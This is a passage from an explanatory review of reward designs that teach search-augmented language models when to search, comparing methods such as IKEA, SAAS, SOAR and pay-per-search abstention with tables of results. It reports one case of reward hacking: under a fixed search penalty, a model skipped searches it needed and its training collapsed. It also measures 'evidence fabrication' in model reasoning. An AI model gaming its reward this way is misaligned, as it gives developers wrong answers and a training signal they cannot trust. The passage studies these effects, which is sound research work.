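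These papers give one score for PopQA instead of separate scores for rare and popular subjects. Their main tests also can't cover facts from after the training cutoff, because the encyclopedia the models search is older than their training data. Most of the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024. If an office changed hands in 2020, a search would return the previous holder, while the model might remember the new one. A model trained this way could learn to rely less on search for the questions where a live search engine would help most.

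### Putting a price on each search

The simplest remedy is to subtract something from the reward for every search. Suppose the price is 0.2 and a model attempts a question four times, with these results:

| Rollout | Result | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Right | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.39 |
| Searches | Right | 0.8 | +0.15 | +0.39 |
| Answers from memory | Right | 1 | +0.35 | +0.91 |
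| Answers from memory | Wrong | 0 | −0.65 | −1.69 |

The mean reward is 0.65. Rollouts that searched scored 0.15 above the mean on average, and those that answered from memory scored 0.15 below it, so training moves the model towards searching on this question, even though the rollout with the highest reward did not search.

If a search always leads to the right answer, searching earns 0.8 every time, and answering from memory earns more on average only when memory is right more than 80% of the time. This is the earlier rule for searching, with a search penalty *k* of 0.2 and no penalty for errors. The model never calculates *p* or *q*, which affect its training as averages over many rollouts.

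Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, even a tiny search penalty discourages searches on questions the model always gets right. When all four rollouts are right and the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, the advantages are −1 for searching and +1 for answering from memory. With a penalty of 0.01, they would still be −1 and +1. A larger penalty mainly changes what happens when memory sometimes fails, because it lowers the accuracy at which answering from memory earns more reward on average than searching.

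Luck also matters when groups of rollouts are small. If the model has a 50% chance of being right from memory, two rollouts without a search will both be right a quarter of the time, and training will then reward the model for guessing.

### How a fixed price goes wrong

Tang and colleagues also trained a model with a fixed penalty on searches. It was less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, and around step 250 its training collapsed as the number of searches fell sharply. They call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward in a way the developer did not intend. Here the model avoided the penalty by skipping searches it needed.

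A fixed penalty per search discourages searching most on questions that need several searches. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each search subtracts 0.2, a question that needs three searches yields at most 0.4, so a guess with a 45% chance of being right would have a higher expected reward. A penalty can also be too high for a model that has not yet learned to search well. If such a model is right 15% of the time from memory and 30% of the time after a search, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the expected reward for searching to 0.10, compared with 0.15 for answering from memory. The model then gets little of the practice that would have improved its searching.

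The training method can also cause a collapse. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and rewards collapsed under GRPO but not under PPO. The penalty for searching probably caused the collapse in Tang and colleagues' case, since they report no such collapse without it.

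Even when training is stable and the reward penalizes searches, the model may not learn to search selectively. In the *Calibrate-Then-Act* experiment on reading files, reinforcement learning alone produced a model that ran the same check on every task, regardless of the penalty.

#### Scaling the reward: OTC

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes OTC, a 2025 method that adds a penalty for tool use to the training objective. OTC multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with each tool call. A wrong answer receives no reward, however few calls the model made.

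*AdaTIR* (2026) tested OTC on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that OTC reduced accuracy, by 14.2% in one comparison. The researchers allowed only one tool call per problem because several calls often made training unstable. They were also presenting a rival method, so they had a reason to find fault with OTC. The problems involved no search index and no rare or recent facts, so the result is only indirect evidence about search.

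#### Balancing easy and hard questions: IKEA

IKEA, the method in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent* (2025), aims to cut needless searches without discouraging useful ones. For a rollout with *n* searches, out of at most *N*, its reward is:

- Right answer: 1 + a(1 − n/N)
- Wrong answer after searching: a small bonus, *b*
- Wrong answer without searching: 0

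With a = 0.6, N = 3 and b = 0.05, a right answer earns 1.6 from memory and 1.4 after one search. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the model tried to look it up. If one search always leads to a right answer, answering from memory gives a higher expected reward only if the model is right more than 87.5% of the time. The 0.05 bonus keeps the model searching on questions where all its rollouts fail. Without it, those failures would push the model towards giving up without searching.

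IKEA also trains on a mix of questions the model can and can't answer from memory. The model searched much less when trained on only easy questions and much more when trained on only hard ones. Both versions did worse than the one trained on the mix. The training questions can therefore affect search behaviour as much as the reward formula does.

*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) retrained IKEA and Search-R1 on the same questions and the same 2018 version of Wikipedia. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for the 7-billion-parameter models.

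| Test | Search-R1 | IKEA |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.461 | 0.482 |
| TriviaQA | 0.636 | 0.659 |
| PopQA | 0.447 | 0.478 |
| HotpotQA | 0.412 | 0.368 |
| 2Wiki | 0.363 | 0.363 |
| MuSiQue | 0.180 | 0.146 |
| Bamboogle | 0.411 | 0.319 |

The first three sets mostly need one fact per question, and IKEA did better on all of them. Questions in the other four require combining several facts, and IKEA did worse on three of those sets. We would expect this if rewarding fewer searches discouraged the second and third searches that harder questions need, but the comparison doesn't prove that this was the cause.

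#### Comparing rollouts and memorising results: R1-Searcher++

R1-Searcher++ (2025) compares the correct rollouts for the same question and favours the one with the fewest searches. If every correct rollout used two searches, none of them loses reward for the second.

The method also trains the model to remember what it finds. According to *Smart-Searcher*, the published version of the work, this continuously adds retrieved information to the model's internal knowledge. A model that has looked up the Arms Trade Treaty once may not need to do so again. But the same mechanism would also store the name of a football coach who might leave next month, and could make the model less likely to check whether the name is still correct.

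Some of the reduction in searches may come from instructions in the prompt instead of the reward. The prompt in *R1-Searcher++* (2025) includes the instruction "Prioritize leveraging your internal knowledge". *AdaSearch* (2025), which trains models to balance memory and search, avoids this problem in its comparisons by using the same prompt for IKEA and two other reward designs.

### Measuring the boundary during training

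A penalty for searching would work better if it applied only to searches the model did not need. As with labels, though, the questions the model can answer without searching change during training. Tang and colleagues found that a model could answer 12.7% of questions without search at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300. They interpret this as growing ability. Memorisation could produce the same rise, because training repeatedly rewards the model for giving the answers to its training questions, and those memorised answers would not help it with new questions.

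Their method, SAAS, measures the boundary again as the model changes. It resembles Kim's counterfactual labels, except that the comparison runs throughout training:

1. The current model attempts each question several times with search disabled and several times with search enabled.
2. If at least two of the attempts without search are right, the question counts as "no search".
3. If none of them is right but at least one attempt with search is, it counts as "need search".
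4. Any other question stays undetermined.

The reward starts with an accuracy score between 0 and 1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Only a fully correct answer can lose points for searching. If *n* is the number of searches and α the price, the deduction is:

- No search: αn
- Need search: α × max(0, n − n_min)
- Undetermined: 0

Here n_min is the smallest number of searches in any correct rollout with search enabled. If n_min is two, a rollout that used three searches loses α, and one that used two loses nothing. A lucky guess after one search would set n_min too low and make necessary searches look redundant.

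SAAS also delays its deductions for searching. In the first stage, the reward depends only on accuracy, so the model can learn to search. The second stage adds the deductions once accuracy on held-out questions stops rising. In a run with a 3-billion-parameter model, searches then fell from about 2.0 per question to under 1.0, while accuracy dipped slightly and recovered.

#### Results

The table gives averages over the seven tests for models with 7 billion parameters, all trained from Qwen2.5. GPT-4 judged the answers.

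| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched when memory was enough | Searches that were redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts | 45.7% | 1.56 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% | 18.9% |
| StepSearch | 47.6% | 1.69 | 99.9% | 24.3% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% | 6.3% |

SAAS made fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG, the most accurate method, and was about one point less accurate. With the smaller models, SAAS was the most accurate, at 45.8% compared with 43.6% for HiPRAG.

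The averages don't show that the larger SAAS model did worse than HiPRAG on Natural Questions. It scored 47.8% with 0.74 searches per question, while HiPRAG scored 56.0% with 1.96. Some of the searches SAAS avoided there may have been useful. On PopQA, the two scored nearly the same, although SAAS made half as many searches.

SAAS was much better at stopping once it had enough evidence than at deciding whether to search at all. It searched on 46% of the questions it could have answered from memory. Plain fine-tuning on successful attempts, with no penalty for searching, gave a rate within seven percentage points of that.

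Removing parts of the method made the smaller model less accurate. Applying the penalty for searching from the start lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. Measuring the boundary only once, before training, without updating it lowered accuracy to 42.8%. Both versions searched slightly less than the full method, so the errors came with too few searches rather than too many.

The threshold of two right answers also mattered. Accuracy was between 43.0% and 43.7% with a threshold of one, three or four. A stricter threshold should lead to more searching but not lower accuracy, so part of this variation may be noise between training runs.

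*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) also works with the current model's knowledge boundary and uses Search-R1's setup, with a Wikipedia collection of about 21 million entries. For each method it compares, it reports the saved version of the model with the highest average score on the tests themselves, which makes the scores higher than they would be on new questions.

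### Rewarding confident searches

*Search Wisely* keeps the reward of 1 or 0, but a rollout that searches earns 1 only if its answer is right and the least probable token in its search queries has a probability above 0.4. The paper treats this probability as the model's confidence in searching. A right answer without any search still earns 1.

The researchers applied this to a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and compared the result with the same model trained further on the ordinary reward.

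| | Ordinary reward | Confidence condition |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on seven tests | 0.309 | 0.344 |
| PopQA score | 0.413 | 0.449 |
| Search steps the model could have answered from memory | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| Errors in steps without a search | 42.0% | 34.7% |

The condition improved accuracy but barely changed over-search. One reason may be that the probability of the least probable token reflects how sure the model is of a query's wording more than whether it needs to search. For example, a model can be sure how to phrase a search for Shannon's birth date even when it already knows the date.

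Errors made without a search fell by more. In one example, the models had to name the country of a football club called Sul América. The ordinary model reasoned towards an answer but never gave one, while the new model searched and correctly answered Brazil.

Like SAAS, the method depends on an earlier training stage. When the researchers used the confidence condition from the start, the model did not learn to search effectively.

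### Rewarding the information a search brings

A reward could also measure directly how much each search helped. Hu and colleagues turned their measure of a search's benefit, the rise in the probability of the right answer, into such a reward. They sample answers from the model with and without the retrieved text, group those that mean the same thing, and add up the probability of the group that matches the right answer. The reward for a search is

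log(probability of the right answer with the text) − log(probability without it)

If a market report raises the probability of the right metal from 0.40 to 0.95, the search's reward is ln(0.95/0.40), or about 0.87. If a misleading page lowers it from 0.40 to 0.30, the reward is about −0.29. A rollout's total reward is 1 for a right final answer, plus λ times the average reward of its searches. Because this bonus is an average, a second search that leaves the probability unchanged halves it.

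Models with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.346 on the seven tests with this reward, and 0.299 when λ was zero, which leaves only the reward for correctness. The best weight was 0.6, but the scores did not rise and fall smoothly around it:

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.299 | 0.327 | 0.315 | 0.346 | 0.304 | 0.320 |

Every positive weight did better than a weight of zero, which supports the idea. But the differences between neighbouring weights suggest that chance moves the score of any one run by a point or two, so the 4.7-point gain at the best weight is probably an overestimate.

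The formula rewards a search for raising the probability of the right answer but includes no penalty for searching. Suppose a search raises the probability of the right treaty from 0.97 to 0.99. The bonus is only about 0.01, but if all the rollouts are right, GRPO magnifies it just as it magnifies a small search penalty, so the model would learn to look up a treaty it already knows.

StepSearch combines information-gain rewards with a penalty for redundant steps, and HiPRAG rewards search steps based on how informative their results are. In Tang and colleagues' tests, models trained with either method searched on practically every question they could have answered from memory, which fits this concern. Hu and colleagues trained and tested on the same question sets as Search-R1 and, like the others, did not split PopQA by popularity or test facts by date.

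Scores from different papers are not directly comparable. The best Search-R1 model with 3 billion parameters averages 0.301 in Hu and colleagues' tests and 0.372 in Huang and colleagues', which use a later version. That gap is larger than most improvements either paper reports.

### Crediting the source of an answer

A model gets the same reward for a correct final answer whether it read the right page or ignored the page and guessed. Huang and colleagues designed SOAR to show which source the model used. SOAR sends each search query to the search engine and also to the model itself, which answers from memory in a separate context without the earlier reasoning. The model then sees the retrieved text and its own recalled answer side by side, labelled by source, and has to declare which one it used.

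The reward has three parts: 1 for a correct answer, a smaller amount for following the required format, and another for an answer that matches the source the model declares. If the model claims to have used a web page that doesn't contain its answer, it loses the third part.

SOAR with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.448 on the seven tests, compared with 0.415 for Search-R1. With 3 billion parameters, the scores were 0.414 and 0.372. A language model also judged how often the reasoning lacked support in the information provided, which the paper calls *evidence fabrication*. For the smaller models, the rate was 16.1% with Search-R1 and 4.1% with SOAR. Most of the difference came from showing the two sources separately, since the rate was 6.8% without the reward for matching them.

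This measure is a poor guide to whether a model should have searched, because it treats reasoning that doesn't depend on the information provided as fabricated, even when the answer is right. Under this measure, 7.6% of Search-R1's correct answers had fabricated reasoning, but some of those answers may have come from reliable memory.

SOAR doesn't try to reduce searching either. Its search rate rose during training and settled at about 1.6 calls per question. It is more useful for teaching a model to weigh a page against its memory, which many models do badly.

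An experiment with misleading evidence supports this. Huang and colleagues replaced the correct text with misleading text in 5% of the training examples, choosing obscure questions the model could answer from memory. SOAR's average fell by 0.019, while Search-R1's and IKEA's fell by about twice as much. With an ordinary reward, a model trained on a few misleading pages can apparently learn to rely on search less in general. The main tests again used the 2018 Wikipedia, though the paper also reports a smaller test with online search. It does not give separate results for rare and popular subjects or for old and new facts.

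### Using a search as a sign of not knowing

Penalizing searches during training can also teach a model when to abstain. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, reward correct answers and penalize searches, then treat the trained model's search requests as a sign that it can't answer correctly from memory. If no search tool is available, a system can replace the request with "I don't know".

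The penalty for searching determines how confident the model must be to answer from memory. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and each search deducts 0.25. If searches succeed 95% of the time, a well-trained model searches when its chance of being right from memory is below 70%. Without the search tool, it would abstain on the same questions. A developer who wants a more cautious model can lower the penalty. Unlike R-Tuning, this method doesn't require finding out in advance which questions the model knows.

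Gul and colleagues tested their method on three sets of factual questions. They report that it searched more selectively than earlier methods for efficient searching and raised accuracy by 7.6% on questions that combine several facts. Its abstentions were comparable to those of methods designed to abstain.

The substitution should fail where need is high but gain is low. In the earlier example of the medieval miller's wife, the model had a 5% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 15% chance after a search. A penalty of 0.2 per search outweighs that gain, so the model would learn to answer from memory. A system that takes the lack of a search request to mean that the model knows the answer would then let the guess through.

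### Learning from other agents

*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to judge its own knowledge by having copies of it work together. One copy receives a question but has no search tool. It can ask two helpers, one that can search Wikipedia and one that can search PubMed, a collection of medical abstracts. Each helper can search or rely on memory, and marks its reply as an answer or a hedge. The first copy then gives a final answer.

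All three share one reward, the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty for each search. Nobody tells a helper when to search or hedge. But a helper that sounds sure of a wrong answer can mislead the first copy and lower the reward for all three.

The researchers analysed a simplified version in which each of two helpers either searches or guesses. In one example, the first helper's search tool is right 90% of the time, the second's is right 30% of the time, and a guess is also right 30% of the time. Each search carries a penalty of 0.05. The only stable outcome is that the first helper searches and the second guesses and hedges. In general, the better-equipped helper searches when its tool's accuracy (q) exceeds that of guessing (p) by more than the penalty (k), which is again the rule q − p > k. If both tools are equally good, there are two stable outcomes, with either helper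 doing the search, and a confident reply is weaker evidence of who is right, so the helpers need different sources.

The researchers trained Google's Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion parameters, using a method other than GRPO. The model attempted each question 32 times. Software grouped the attempts by their sequence of actions, such as "ask, search, answer", and found the sequence with the highest average reward. The researchers then trained the model on the best attempt that used that sequence. Choosing the sequence by its average reward makes a lucky guess less likely to become a training example.

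Afterwards, each helper worked alone. The table compares each one with the same model given only instructions and examples. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the brackets show the share of questions for which the model searched.

| Search tool and questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, PopQA | 0.338 (99.5%) | 0.321 (48.0%) |
| PubMed, PopQA | 0.112 (97.7%) | 0.235 (19.1%) |
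| PubMed, medical questions | 0.577 (98.4%) | 0.568 (22.8%) |
| Wikipedia, medical questions | 0.423 (97.2%) | 0.538 (18.2%) |
| Wikipedia, EntityQuestions | 0.521 (99.4%) | 0.434 (36.2%) |

Before training, the model searched almost every time, even when the question was about films and the tool searched a medical database. Training removed most of those harmful searches. When the tool suited the questions, the model kept nearly the same score with at most half as many searches. It had learned something about whether a search would help, as well as whether it needed one, since it searched for PopQA subjects more than twice as often with Wikipedia as with PubMed.

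The trained model was also better at choosing which questions to search on. The researchers allowed only a fixed share of searches and used them where the model was most inclined to search. The trained model's choices raised accuracy much faster than the original's, which were barely better than random. When the first copy was told which helper had sent each reply, the link between confidence and accuracy weakened, because it could rely on the helper's identity instead of the hedges in the reply.

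This experiment is more informative about rare facts than the others because the researchers removed the more popular half of PopQA. They did not compare levels of popularity within the remaining half or test facts from after the training cutoff. The last row of the table shows that the trained model did worse on EntityQuestions, which it had not trained on and which consists largely of obscure facts. It searched on only 36% of the questions and scored almost nine points lower than before. A version trained on labels for when to answer and when to hedge scored even lower, at 0.373, and searched on 13% of the questions.
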